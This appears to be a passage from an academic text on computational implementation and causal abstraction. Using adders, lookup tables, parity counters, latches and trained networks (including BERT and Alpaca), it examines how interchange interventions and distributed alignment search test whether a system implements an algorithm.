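Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, defend functionalism by separating the naming of states from the discovery of how a system is organised. They grant that names depend on an observer, but a voltage opens or closes a transistor whatever we call it. Unlike a choice of names, a way of dividing up a system's states can be wrong, because it predicts what interventions will do. The three-level gate is harder for them than a change of names, since the AND and OR readings group the voltages differently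 and neither makes a false prediction. They would let the system's dynamics select the level of detail, and they mention effective information as one way to do this. For this gate, effective information selects the three-level table, so they would face Dewhurst's difficulty about comparing devices. They also accept that the choice of measure depends on one's theory of consciousness.

Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, classify 14 objections to consciousness in digital systems without taking sides. They use a simpler gate with two voltages, 0 and 5, which is an AND gate if 5 volts counts as 1 and an OR gate if 0 volts does. Both readings group the voltages in the same way and differ only in the names, and Ma and Kanai readily concede that the choice is the observer's in such cases. Campero and colleagues use the gate to raise a problem for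 theories that explain consciousness by representations but hold that those representations should not depend on a further user who interprets them.

They also use the gate to illustrate the objection behind Maudlin's Olympia, that experience cannot depend on what would have happened. The gate is a poorer example than Olympia, because the AND and OR readings imply the same behavior for every input, and therefore the same counterfactuals.

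## An adder and a lookup table: same answers, different effects of intervention

The three-level gate is one device that fits two computations. Two devices can also produce the same output for every input in different ways. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used an extreme case of this to attack the view that intelligence is only a capacity for the right behaviour.

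His target was a refined version of the Turing test. In the original test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. The refined version has no judge and counts a system as intelligent in conversation if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

Block then imagines a machine that can converse for up to an hour. People can type only a finite, though enormous, number of different conversations in that time. A team with unlimited patience could therefore list all those in which every second sentence is a sensible reply, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types its second sentence. After each later remark, it picks one of the conversations that begin with everything typed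 so far and types the next sentence. In another version, the team arranges the replies as a tree, with one reply to each possible remark and a branch for each remark the interrogator might type next.

The machine replies sensibly whatever the interrogator types, so unlike Putnam's rock it satisfies every counterfactual about its inputs. Block nevertheless thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of all its clever replies in advance. He adds that it would be no more intelligent if the list had arisen by accident, since its processing would be just as simple. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it, a view he calls psychologism. He admits he cannot say much about what richer processing would involve.

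Block estimates that the list would contain roughly 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He argues that the machine needs only to be logically possible, because he is attacking a view about the concept of intelligence. Daniel Dennett suggested amending that view to require that a system avoid this combinatorial explosion. Block answered that this concedes his point, since the new requirement is about internal processing.

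Another objection is that Block has simply given "intelligent" a new meaning. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. When we learn the man's method, we stop thinking he is a genius, but we don't feel that we have changed the meaning of the word. *Behaviorism and psychologism* offers a different reply, that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes.

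We can leave that dispute open here, because we can ask whether a calculator carries when it adds without deciding whether it is intelligent. A table with sixteen rows is enough to raise this question, so the table need not be astronomically large.

### Two devices that add

Suppose two devices each add a pair of numbers from 0 to 3. In binary, each number has a high digit worth 2 and a low digit worth 1.

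The adder starts with the low digits. The low digit of its answer is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and the carry is 1 if both are. It then adds the carry to the two high digits:

answer = 2 × (first high digit + second high digit + carry) + low digit of the answer.

For 1 + 3, or 01 + 11 in binary, both low digits are 1, so the low digit of the answer is 0 and the carry is 1. The high digits are 0 and 1, so the answer is 2 × (0 + 1 + 1) + 0 = 4.

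The other device has a table with a row for each of the sixteen possible pairs of inputs. The inputs select a row, and the device displays the number in it. The causal model of the adder has two internal variables, the low digit and the carry, while the model of the table has one, the selected row. Both devices give the correct sum for all sixteen pairs.

If the base is 0 + 0 and the source is 1 + 3, copying the carry from the source into the base makes the adder give 2, because the carry of 1 is added to two high digits of 0. Copying the selected row makes the table give 4, the source's whole answer. If we treat the selected row as the carry and try all 256 combinations of base and source, the table's answer matches the adding algorithm's prediction in only 48. The table's interchange intervention accuracy is about 19 per cent, although its ordinary accuracy is 100 per cent.

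A defender of the table could object that the selected row contains more information than the carry, so copying all of it changes too much. Perhaps a set of rows should count as "the carry is 1". The obvious set is the rows where both numbers are odd (1 + 1, 1 + 3, 3 + 1 and 3 + 3). These rows hold 2, 4, 4 and 6, so setting the carry to 1 would be ambiguous, as setting total cholesterol was.

The defender can remove the ambiguity with a rule that chooses the row according to the input. For 0 + 0, the rule would select the row for 1 + 1, which holds 2, the adder's output when its carry is forced to 1. But for 0 + 1, forcing the carry to 1 makes the adder output 3, and all four rows in the set hold even numbers. The set of rows that counts as a carry must therefore also vary with the input. For 0 + 1, it would have to include a row such as 3 + 0, although adding 3 and 0 involves no carry.

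| Input | Adder's answer with the carry forced to 1 | Rows that hold this answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 + 0 | 2 | 0 + 2, 1 + 1, 2 + 0 |
| 0 + 1 | 3 | 0 + 3, 1 + 2, 2 + 1, 3 + 0 |
| 2 + 1 | 5 | 2 + 3, 3 + 2 |
| 2 + 2 | 6 | 3 + 3 |
| 3 + 2 | 7 | None |

With this much freedom, the defender can nearly always find a suitable row, but not when the carry is forced to 1 in 3 + 2 or 2 + 3. The adder then gives 2 × (1 + 1 + 1) + 1 = 7, and the largest number in the table is 6, so no rule for selecting rows can match it.

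In these cases the low digit and the carry are both 1. No ordinary input produces this combination, since the low digit is 1 only when the inputs' low digits differ and the carry is 1 only when both of them are 1. The adder stores the two results separately, so we can change one without changing the other. The defender can't exclude these cases as artificial, because the carry also takes the forced value in ordinary runs such as 1 + 3, and an exact transformation must cover every intervention under consideration on the algorithm. Of the 256 combinations of base and source, 8 require an output of 7, so the defender can score at most 248, or about 97 per cent.

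### Rewriting the table

This result assumes that the interventions don't change the stored entries. If we can rewrite them, we can set the carry to 1 by adding 2 to the twelve entries for sums with no carry from the low digits, and set it to 0 by subtracting 2 from the other four. Each rewritten table matches the adder with its carry set to the same value on every input, including 3 + 2.

Whether rewriting the entries is an ordinary intervention depends on the low-level model. If the entries are part of the function that turns a selected row into an answer, rewriting them replaces that function, so it is an interventional rather than an ordinary intervention. Translations that leave the displayed answer unchanged don't help in this model, because they keep the old mechanisms and the answer still comes from some row of the original table. The triviality theorem doesn't apply to such a table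 because the theorem assumes output-surjectivity, roughly that some internal state leads to each possible output.

If the model instead has a variable for each entry, we can put a 7 in the table by ordinary interventions. The entries still can't stand for the carry by themselves, because they are the same whether or not the input needs a carry. But a translation could combine them with the inputs and the selected row, and the missing 7 would no longer be an obstacle. Modelling the hardware in more detail can also make a 7 possible. In a memory chip with a separate line for each row, we could switch on two lines at once, and in some designs the entries 101 and 010 would combine into 111, which is 7 in binary.

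So the table fails to carry only under some choices of variables and permitted operations, as Geiger and colleagues' thesis allows. But there is a good reason not to permit rewriting the table. Whoever rewrites it must first work out the new sums, and so does the arithmetic that the carry was supposed to do. In the adder, we set one variable to 1, whatever the input, and the rest of the mechanism computes the answer. Someone interested only in control may think this difference unimportant, because the rewritten table does give the predicted answers.

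### Equivalence on inputs and equivalence under intervention

Input-output equivalence concerns only interventions on inputs. For the adder and the table, it requires the same answers in sixteen cases but does not restrict what happens between the inputs and the answer.

Interventional equivalence also requires the two systems to respond alike to matched interventions on their internal variables. For the carry, this adds sixteen more informative cases, one for each input with the carry flipped. Interventional equivalence implies input-output equivalence, but not the other way round. It is also less definite, since someone must first state which internal variables match and which operations to permit.

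Block's machine has the same gap on a larger scale. Suppose Aunt Bertha believes that her sister lives in Leeds. Changing that one belief would change many of her answers, such as those about the train journey, the weather there and when she last visited. Nothing in the machine corresponds to the belief, so to produce the same changes, the team would have to rewrite every reply in the list that depends on where the sister lives.

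### What the table does implement

Chalmers considers such tables when he discusses automata with input and output. Each position in Block's tree records everything the interrogator has typed, so we can label the positions as we labelled the lists of coins. On the simple definition, a "giant lookup table" may then implement every automaton with the same behaviour.

Chalmers is not sure that it does. Any real tree is finite, so states at its edge have no successors and some of the required transitions would fail. But he asks whether a human with a finite lifetime is any better off, and he is troubled by the idea that even an infinite table would be as conscious as a person.

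Chalmers gives another argument that leads to the same trouble. By a theorem about finite automata, any two with the same input-output dependencies implement a common, simpler automaton that also has them. Suppose that whenever a system implements two automata that both produce its behaviour, and one implements the other, the system's mental properties come from the simpler one. Then two systems that behave alike would have the same mental properties, and functionalism would reduce to behaviourism. A functionalist has to reject that principle or stop using such automata as the basis of the mind. He takes the second option and uses combinatorial-state automata.

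The simplest description that the adder and the table share contains only the two inputs and the answer. Both devices implement it, so both of them add. The table also implements a lookup algorithm, which uses the inputs to select a row and returns the number in it. This algorithm predicts that copying the selected row from 1 + 3 into 0 + 0 will give 4, which it does, and its predictions are right for all 256 combinations of base and source. The adder doesn't implement this lookup if we match its internal variables to the row, because the low digit and the carry have only four combinations of values and there are sixteen rows.

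A device can look up stored answers and still carry. We could build the adder out of two smaller tables. One has four rows and gives the low digit and the carry for each pair of low digits. The other has eight rows and gives the total of the two high digits and the carry. If we force the carry to 1 in 3 + 2, the eight-row table gives 3, the low digit is 1, and the device displays 7. The device carries because the carry is a separate variable that the rest of the device uses. An ordinary logic gate is also equivalent to a small table.

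### When the difference matters

One might reply that a difference no normal run reveals does not matter. Block quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett, who thought that if a robot behaved in just the ways essential to speaking a language, we could credit it with knowing the language as rightfully as we credit a human speaker, even if its internal mechanisms were entirely different. Block partly agrees. It would be chauvinism to call Martians who talked, joked and traded with us unintelligent because their minds worked differently. Block's argument rules out only one kind of mechanism and does not require all intelligent beings to work the same way.

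The reply is also right about some uses of a calculator. If the calculator only ever receives the sixteen inputs, never breaks and nobody alters it, a user gains nothing by knowing whether it carries. But Geiger and colleagues point out that we almost never want to understand just one system, on an exactly specified set of inputs, at one time. We usually see a small sample of a system's behavior and want to know what it will do in other circumstances, including after further learning.

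Damage affects the two devices differently. If the adder's carry sticks at 0, its answers to 1 + 1, 1 + 3, 3 + 1 and 3 + 3 are 2 too low. If the carry sticks at 1, the other twelve answers are 2 too high. A fault in one entry of the table makes only one sum wrong, possibly by a different amount. Errors can therefore be evidence about the algorithm even when we can't look inside. A pupil who answers 22 to 27 + 5 has probably added column by column and forgotten the carry.

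The devices also differ in what it takes to extend them to larger numbers. To add numbers up to 7, the adder needs one more column that works like the others, while the table needs 48 new rows, for a total of 64. For numbers up to 255, the adder needs eight columns and the table needs 65,536 rows. Calling the rewritten table a device that carries would give us the wrong expectations about how to extend it and how damage would affect it, because nothing in it functions as a carry when nobody is rewriting it.

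For systems that learn, the most important difference is in how they handle new inputs. A system that has memorised sums has no stored answer for a pair that was not in its training data, but one that adds by columns can often handle it. Some networks move from memorising to calculating as training continues. Geiger and colleagues report evidence that knowing a network's internal variables helps predict its behaviour on new inputs. In one kind of task, a language model decides whether a price lies between two numbers, and researchers vary details that should not matter, such as whether the price is in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Finding the causally relevant variables, using only linear translations, helped them predict how models would behave on such variants, including some where other prediction methods could fail. Roughly, the models answered correctly when they had matched the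 new input to the algorithm they already used.

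## A parity counter: computation over time and with feedback

The adder and the table each receive one input, give one answer and stop. Many computations read their inputs one after another and store information about the earlier ones. A parity counter reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and tracks whether the number of 1s so far is even (state 0) or odd (state 1). Reading a 0 leaves the state unchanged, and reading a 1 flips it.

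If a model used a single variable for the machine's state, that variable would depend on itself, because each new state depends on the old one. The usual solution is to unroll the machine by using a separate variable for the state at each step. The starting state, S0, is 0. S1 depends on S0 and the first input, S2 on S1 and the second input, and so on. Each later state is 1 if exactly one of the two values it depends on is 1, and 0 otherwise. On the input 1, 0, 1, the four states are 0, 1, 1, 0.

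| Run on the input 1, 0, 1 | S0 | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| S1 set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| State held at 0 throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| State held at 1 from S1 onward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, we change the state at one moment and the machine then follows its normal rule, so it gives the answer for 0, 0, 1. In the third, the state stays at 0 whatever the input, as if a fault had fixed a memory wire at that value. In the last row, we hold the state at 1, the value it already had at S1. Setting S1 alone to 1 would have changed nothing, but holding the state at 1 stops the third input from reversing it. The difference between setting a value once and holding it also explains why Cam stayed at home when "Bea is helping" was held at true from the start.

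In the unrolled model, these are ordinary interventions on different sets of variables. A model with a single variable for the state could not distinguish them. The lesions to the 6502 were all lasting, since each lesioned transistor stayed on for the whole run. They could show that a game needs a part, but not what would happen if the part had a different value at one step.

### A memory made of two gates

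A physical counter needs something that keeps the state between inputs. Two NOR gates can do this if each feeds its output into the other. A NOR gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 0. The device is called a latch. Its two inputs are Set and Reset, and the gates' outputs are M and N.

- M is 1 if Reset and N are both 0, and 0 otherwise.
- N is 1 if Set and M are both 0, and 0 otherwise.

| Set | Reset | Values of M and N that satisfy both equations |
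|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | M = 1, N = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | M = 0, N = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | M = 0, N = 0 |
| 0 | 0 | M = 1, N = 0, or M = 0, N = 1 |

A circuit stores a 1 by briefly raising Set, and a 0 by briefly raising Reset. Both inputs then return to 0, and the latch keeps the stored value. The latch therefore acts as a memory in the last row, the only row where the equations have two solutions. Which solution holds depends on which input was last at 1, and the model has no variable for that.

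The equation that defines an exact transformation requires each model to reach exactly one state under an intervention, and the latch does not meet this requirement. Geiger and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that no variable depends on itself, and they say that it sometimes makes sense to "unravel" a cyclic system through time.

We can unroll the latch by supposing that each gate takes one tick to respond. The values of M and N at each tick then depend only on values at the tick before. Suppose the latch holds a 0 and Set is 1 for two ticks.

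| Tick | Set | M | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The latch now holds a 1 and will keep it. The unrolled model also shows which interventions count as writing a bit. If we leave Set and Reset at 0 and force M to 1 for a single tick, N is still 1 at that tick, so both gates output 0 at the next one, then both output 1, and they alternate forever. (Real gates never take exactly equal times, so a real latch would soon settle, but the model doesn't determine which bit it would settle on.) If we force M to 1 for two ticks, or set M to 1 and N to 0 together for one, the latch stores the 1. The algorithm's state therefore corresponds to M and N together. States where the two outputs are equal stand for neither 0 nor 1, like the unassigned states of the hand-built network.

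### Models with cycles

Unrolling requires knowing how long each part takes to respond, and it multiplies the number of variables. A cyclic causal model keeps one variable for each quantity and lets the variables depend on one another. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of prices, which both affect and depend on the quantities supplied and demanded. The underlying process is acyclic over time, but cycles appear when we approximate the process over time or describe only the states where it comes to rest.

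An economist can then ask what a tax would do to the settled price without modelling every transaction, but the equations may have many solutions or none. If two variables each copy the other, any shared value is a solution. If the second copies the first but the first equals the second plus 1, there is no solution. Similarly, a logic gate that inverts its own output has no settled state and keeps switching.

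An intervention can give a model more than one solution. The latch has one solution when Set is 0 and Reset is 1, but it has two if someone then sets Reset to 0. Bongers and colleagues show that dropping a variable is not always possible in a cyclic model. This matters because dropping variables is one of the three steps of a constructive abstraction.

They define a class of "simple" models that avoid these difficulties. A model is simple if the equations for each group of its variables have exactly one solution given the values of everything else. It remains simple after we intervene on it or drop variables, so the equation for exact transformations is well defined for it without changes. The latch is not simple, because storing a bit in this way requires two settled states under the same inputs. The restriction to simple models therefore excludes the memory that a parity counter needs.

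A cycle in a model need not correspond to a loop in the hardware. Geiger and colleagues derive a cyclic model from an acyclic model of bubble sort. They start with the coarser version that records only the list after each pass, and merge each position's values over time into a single variable. For the list 3, 2, 1, the variable for the first position holds the sequence 2, 1, 1, 1, ... and the variable for the second holds 1, 2, 2, 2, .... The sequences must together form a valid run, so each variable depends on the others. Keeping only the value that each sequence settles on removes this dependence.

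### What settled states leave out

Even when a system has a unique settled state, describing it by that state alone loses information about interventions. Mooij (2026), in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, illustrates this with a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open, simplified from an example by Yumi Iwasaki and Herbert Simon. Once the water level stops changing, three equations describe the system.

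- Outflow = inflow.
- Outflow = drain area × √pressure.
- Pressure = gravity × depth.

Suppose the inflow is 2, in units where the drain area and gravity are both 1. The outflow then settles at 2, the pressure at 4 and the depth at 4. In these units, the depth always settles at the square of the inflow, so someone could use the tub to square numbers.

We can test that description by setting the depth to 1 in three ways, each of which overrides a different equation.

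| How we keep the depth at 1 | Equation we override | Outflow | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail out the excess water | Outflow = inflow | 1 | 1 |
| Widen the drain | Outflow = drain area × √pressure | 2 | 1 |
| Press a lid onto the water | Pressure = gravity × depth | 2 | 4 |

An ordinary causal model gives each variable its own equation, so "set the depth to 1" can mean only one of these. Mooij's models keep variables and equations separate, and an intervention must specify the equation it replaces as well as the variable and its value. This ambiguity differs from the one about total cholesterol, which was removed by adding detail about HDL and LDL. We already know every quantity in the settled tub, but we still have to specify which mechanism the intervention replaces.

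Some combinations leave no settled state. If a regulator holds the drain pressure at 1 regardless of the water's depth, the outflow is 1 while the inflow is 2, so the water rises until it overflows.

The direction of dependence can also change once the tub settles. While the tub fills, depth determines pressure and pressure determines outflow. Once it has settled, inflow alone determines outflow, outflow and drain size determine pressure, and pressure determines depth. Widening the drain raises the outflow at first, but in the settled state the depth is lower and the outflow is still 2.

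A model of settled states alone also leaves out the effects of brief interventions. If someone removes a bucket of water from the tub, it refills to a depth of 4. A brief pulse on a latch's Set input, by contrast, changes what the latch stores until the next pulse. Whether a device has a memory depends on how long the effects of a brief intervention last, so testing for memory requires a model that includes time.

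### One step of the algorithm, many steps of the hardware

A single latch is not enough to build the counter, because if its output directly determined its next value, it would keep flipping for as long as the input was 1. Engineers therefore commonly use two latches and a clock signal. One latch takes in the new state while the other still holds the old one, and then the second latch copies the first.

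Suppose one clock cycle lasts 20 ticks. The second latch at tick 20 corresponds to S1, at tick 40 to S2, and at tick 60 to S3. Setting S1 means writing to the latch at tick 20. The abstraction ignores everything between these ticks, so an intervention at tick 27 has no counterpart in the algorithm, which has no variable for the middle of a step.

A fixed timetable fails when steps vary in length. Suppose a processor keeps the parity in a register. For each input, it reads and tests the input, flips the register if the input is 1, and moves to the next input. If each instruction takes one tick, a 1 takes four ticks and a 0 takes three. The register flips for the last time at tick 10 on the input 1, 0, 1, and at tick 9 on 0, 0, 1. So at the end of tick 9, the register holds S2 in the first run and S3 in the second.

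Suppose we run an interchange intervention on S2 with 1, 0, 1 as the base input and 0, 0, 1 as the source input. S2 is 0 in the source, so under the algorithm the final state should be 1. If we copy the register at tick 9 in both runs, we transfer a 1, which the program then flips to 0. If we instead copy the register's value from the end of the source's second step, tick 6, to the end of the base's second step, tick 7, the result is 1, as predicted. The program implements the counter, and the first test failed only because it matched the runs by tick instead of by step.

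The mapping thus has to follow events, such as the program moving to the next input. Causal abstraction can probably do this with a translation that indexes the register's values by step. But the rule for finding the step must not depend on the answer we hope to get. The register takes both values in most runs, so someone free to pick a tick for each pair of runs could nearly always find the value that the algorithm predicts. The defender of the lookup table relied on the same freedom when choosing a row to suit each input.

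We don't need to specify in advance when to read bubble sort's final answer. The list 3, 1, 2 is in order after one pass and 3, 2, 1 after two, but further passes change nothing, so we can read the answer as the value on which the list settles. We can tell from this when the whole computation has ended, but not when each step has.

### Loops with no fixed length

Icard, in *From Programs to Causal Models*, describes a program whose running time nobody can know in advance. It simulates a race in which a tortoise starts at position 1 and a hare at position 0. At each step, the tortoise moves forward by 1. The hare stays put with probability 3/4 and otherwise jumps forward between 1 and 7 places, with equal probability for each distance. The program stops when the hare is level with the tortoise or ahead of it. The hare also averages 1 place per step, and it catches up with probability 1, but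 there is no limit on how long this may take. If the tortoise were slightly faster, the hare might never catch up.

Unrolling the program gives two infinite chains of variables, one for the tortoise's position at each step and one for the hare's. The probability that the hare has caught up by the second step is about 0.36. If we set the hare's position after the first step to 1, the probability falls to about 0.21, because most successful first jumps would have taken it past 1.

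An intervention can also change how long the program runs. Suppose that, in one run, the hare jumps 1 place, then none, then 3, and catches the tortoise at position 4. If we set the hare's position after the first step to 0 and keep the later jumps, it reaches only 3, and the program continues. The hare then has a 3 in 14 chance of catching up at the fourth step. A model with exactly three steps would have no variable for that step.

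Ibeling and Icard (2019), in *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning*, extend causal models to infinitely many variables. Each variable has a whole-number time and depends only on variables with earlier times. Ibeling and Icard show that for every computable model of this kind, a program in a certain class responds in the same way to every computable intervention, and that every program in that class matches such a model in the same way.

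To turn a model into a program, we write a loop that computes the value of each variable, first computing any earlier values it needs. To turn a program into a model, we find the mechanism for each variable by running the program with every other variable held fixed and recording the value it writes to that variable. The second construction works only if holding a variable at the value it would have had anyway changes nothing, which is why it fails for the program about Bea and Cam. The program must also give every variable a value under every computable intervention. A race that stops early leaves later positions blank, so we need a value such as "undefined" for them, just as the bubble-sort model has a blank value for positions beyond the end of the list.

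The time order makes the two kinds of model agree. Without it, a loop in a program and a cycle in a set of equations mean different things. Suppose a program starts with M, N, Set and Reset all at 0, then repeatedly computes M from N and N from M, in that order. It settles on M = 1 and N = 0. If it computes N first, it settles on M = 0 and N = 1. The equations allow both answers, while the program's order of operations determines which one it gives.

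Ibeling and Icard also consider models where each variable depends only on variables at the previous time step. If one variable influences another more than one step later in such a model, some variable in between must carry the influence. A counter whose first input affects its hundredth state must therefore keep a trace of that input at every step in between, although the trace need not be a parity bit.

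Icard proves that, for programs in general, no procedure can always determine whether one variable directly influences another. If it does, a search through pairs of interventions will eventually find a difference, but if it doesn't, the search may never end. This limit does not apply in principle to hardware with a finite number of parts, each with a finite number of states, though there can still be far too many combinations to try.

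### Networks that track a state

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time, applying the same weights at every step and carrying forward a list of numbers called its hidden state. Unrolling the network gives one hidden state per item, so its steps line up with those of an algorithm that also reads one item at a time. The remaining task is to find the algorithm's variables within each hidden state.

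In 2024, Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained recurrent networks to read a sequence and then repeat it. Larger networks gave each position its own direction in the hidden state, but the smallest ones distinguished positions by magnitude. For example, the sequence 4, 7, 2 might be stored as 4.72, with each item at a tenth of the scale of the one before. To replace the 7 with a 1, we have to identify and subtract the 4, read the 7, and then replace 0.7 with 0.1, which gives 4.12. Rotating the coordinates doesn't separate the items, because all three lie along the same line. The researchers tested this account by learning a scaling factor for each position and using it to change individual items.

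Geiger and colleagues call these "onion" representations and cite them as a case where rotations are not enough and the translation must be non-linear. They take this as a reason not to assume linearity in the definition of a feature. However, sufficiently flexible non-linear maps can make almost any algorithm fit.

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, processes the positions in a sequence in parallel through a fixed number of layers, rather than updating one hidden state at each position. If each layer handled one step of the counter, a network with 32 layers could track the parity of at most 32 inputs. Combining results in pairs is much faster, because each round doubles the number of inputs covered, so ten rounds cover 1,024.

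The circuit that compares pairs outputs C = 1 exactly when the number of 1s among its four inputs is even, so C gives the same information as the counter's state after four steps. B1 corresponds to S2 with 0 and 1 exchanged, but no variable in the circuit corresponds to S3, the parity of the first three inputs. Both devices implement the same coarser algorithm, which reads two inputs at a time, so intervening only on S2 in the counter and B1 in the circuit cannot distinguish them.

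Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied transformers trained or fine-tuned to work out the order of a set of objects after a series of rearrangements. They copied internal activations between runs and compared the effects with the predictions of several candidate algorithms. The networks consistently learned one of two methods. One closely resembles the grouping method, which combines neighbouring rearrangements and then combines the results. The other begins with a shortcut, the parity of the rearrangements, meaning whether they amount to an odd or even number of swaps. For three objects, parity narrows the six possible orders to three, and the network then chooses among them by grouping. Networks that learned the first method tended to generalise better and learn faster.

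A network that works by grouping can still contain the counter's state at every position. On the input 1, 0, 1, the final values at the three positions could be 1, 1 and 0, matching S1, S2 and S3. This match doesn't show that the network runs the counter, because each position may have computed its value from its own groups of inputs. In that case, if we set the first position's final value to 0, the others stay at 1 and 0, whereas in the counter they would change to 0 and 1.

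## A network trained to compare pairs: testing for an algorithm by interchange

The circuit that compares pairs is one way to solve a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. In the usual form, a chimpanzee sees two diamonds and chooses between two smiling faces and a smiling face paired with a frowning one. The right choice is the two smiling faces, which resemble the diamonds only in that they match each other. In hierarchical equality, the version that researchers give to neural networks, the network sees two pairs and must judge whether the relation in the first pair, same or different, also holds in the second.

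David Premack introduced a version of the task in 1983, and psychologists have used it since as a test of abstract thought. In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues report that humans and chimpanzees have succeeded at it, while other primates and pigeons have not. Children can succeed from about the age of two but, like chimpanzees, need the help of explicit symbols. Many more species, even bees, can notice that two objects are the same. Some researchers concluded that comparing relations requires a mind that manipulates symbols, and that neural networks could not generalise in the right way.

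Networks can learn the task by ordinary training and handle objects that were not in the training data, provided that a pattern across many units represents each object. But this success concerns only inputs and outputs. M* also gives every correct answer, even though no part of it compares only the second pair.

### Learning where to intervene

In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a small network with three layers of ReLU units on 1.92 million examples of the task. The network received each object as a list of random numbers. It answered every test example correctly, although none of the test objects had appeared in training.

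To test whether this network compares each pair first, a researcher has to specify which part of it holds each comparison. In the hand-built network, H1 and H2 held the first comparison by design. A trained network comes with no such assignment, and earlier researchers tried groups of units one after another. Geiger, Wu and colleagues instead learned the assignment with a method they called distributed alignment search (DAS). *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this general strategy "what-then-where" because the researcher first proposes an algorithm and then looks for its variables in the network.

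The method has six steps.

1. Freeze the network, so that its weights stay the same throughout.
2. Use the algorithm to work out the expected answers. Suppose the base is a circle, a circle, a star and a square, and the source is a cross, a moon, a heart and a heart. The first pair matches in the base and differs in the source. If we copy the first comparison from the source into the base, both comparisons become "different", and the algorithm's answer changes from False to True. Geiger and colleagues generated 640,000 such examples, some with two sources and both comparisons replaced.
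3. Choose a layer of the network and the number of dimensions, k, that each comparison will occupy. Start with some rotation R of the layer's coordinates.
4. Run the network on the base and on the source, and record the layer's values in each run. Rotate both lists of values with R, overwrite k of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's, and rotate the result back.
5. Let the rest of the network continue from the altered values, and read off the probability p that it gives to the expected answer.
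6. Adjust R so that p rises across the examples, and repeat from step 4.

The quantity that the last step reduces is called the loss:

loss(R) = − Σ log p(expected answer), summing over all the examples.

An example adds about 0.1 to the loss if the network gives the expected answer a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if that probability is 0.1. Gradient descent, the procedure also used to train the network's weights, computes how a small change to each entry of R would affect the loss and adjusts all the entries slightly to lower it.

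R is an alignment map, an invertible function that we apply to a network's internal state before matching parts of that state to the algorithm's variables. For a layer of 16 units, R has 120 independent angles to adjust. The swap in step 4 is an interventional rather than an ordinary intervention, because the coordinates we don't overwrite still depend on the base. After the search, Geiger and colleagues measure the IIA of the resulting alignment.

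### Whole units and rotated directions

Geiger and colleagues compared the learned rotation with two ways of matching each comparison to whole units. In one, they tried windows of neighbouring units and kept the best. In the other, they replaced the learned rotation with a nearby one that only reorders the units or reverses their signs. The figures below are for the first layer, and guessing would give about 50 per cent.

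| How the two comparisons correspond to the first layer | IIA |
|---|---|
| Best window of neighbouring units | 60% |
| Learned rotation, rounded to whole units | 73% |
| Learned rotation, 1 of 16 dimensions for each comparison | 88% |
| Learned rotation, 2 of 16 dimensions for each comparison | 97% |
| Learned rotation, 8 of 16 dimensions for each comparison | 100% |

So the network represents the two comparisons separately, but along directions that run across many units, and each unit takes part in both comparisons. Someone who tested only whole units would have wrongly concluded that the network does not use the two-comparison algorithm.

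The windows are a weak baseline because they cover few of the possible groups. There are about 600 million ways to choose 16 units out of 32. Geiger and colleagues estimate that testing them all would take 6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 19 years, while DAS took just over eight minutes. The figure of 60 per cent is also doubtful, because the paper gives the same nine scores for the window search in this network and in a much larger language model, which looks like a copying mistake.

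Geiger and colleagues report the rotation's best scores from three runs, measured on the same examples they used to fit it. Memorisation is unlikely to explain a score of 100 per cent, given 640,000 examples and so few angles. Later researchers have often been stricter. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025), for example, reports the score on swaps that the search did not use.

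The two-comparison algorithm never scored above 67 per cent in the second layer and stayed near 50 in the third, probably because the network has combined the comparisons by then. If a layer holds only the final answer, a swap carries over the source's whole answer, which is right half the time, as it was for D2 in M*.

Geiger and colleagues also tested an algorithm whose only internal variable is the identity of the first object. It solves the task perfectly, but it scored about 50 per cent in the first layer. They then fitted a second rotation within the directions that held the first comparison, and did not find the first object's identity there either. This check matters because a swap can have the predicted effect even if the network has not yet made the comparison. In the circuit that compares pairs, copying the inputs A1 and A2 together from the source has the same effect on the output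 as copying B1, because the circuit then computes B1 from the copied inputs.

A second experiment shows the problem in practice. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. For example, if a man is talking to someone in a taxi, he is talking to someone in a car. Negation reverses the direction of the implication, so people who are not playing sitars may still be playing instruments. The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the first word implies the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. Its IIA was 100 per cent in the ninth layer, with each variable assigned 256 of the 768 dimensions.

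But this time the second rotation separated the supposed "implies" variable into the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 98 per cent. The network was storing both words at that point and had not yet computed the verdict. The algorithm with the "implies" variable is still a correct abstraction, since we can merge all the word pairs that give the same verdict. But it is misleading about when the network computes the verdict, and a perfect IIA did not reveal this.

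### How Alpaca checks a price

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a model they had not trained for the purpose. Alpaca is a version of the language model LLaMA that can follow instructions, and it has 7 billion weights. They asked Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between two amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gave it a price. Alpaca was right 85 per cent of the time.

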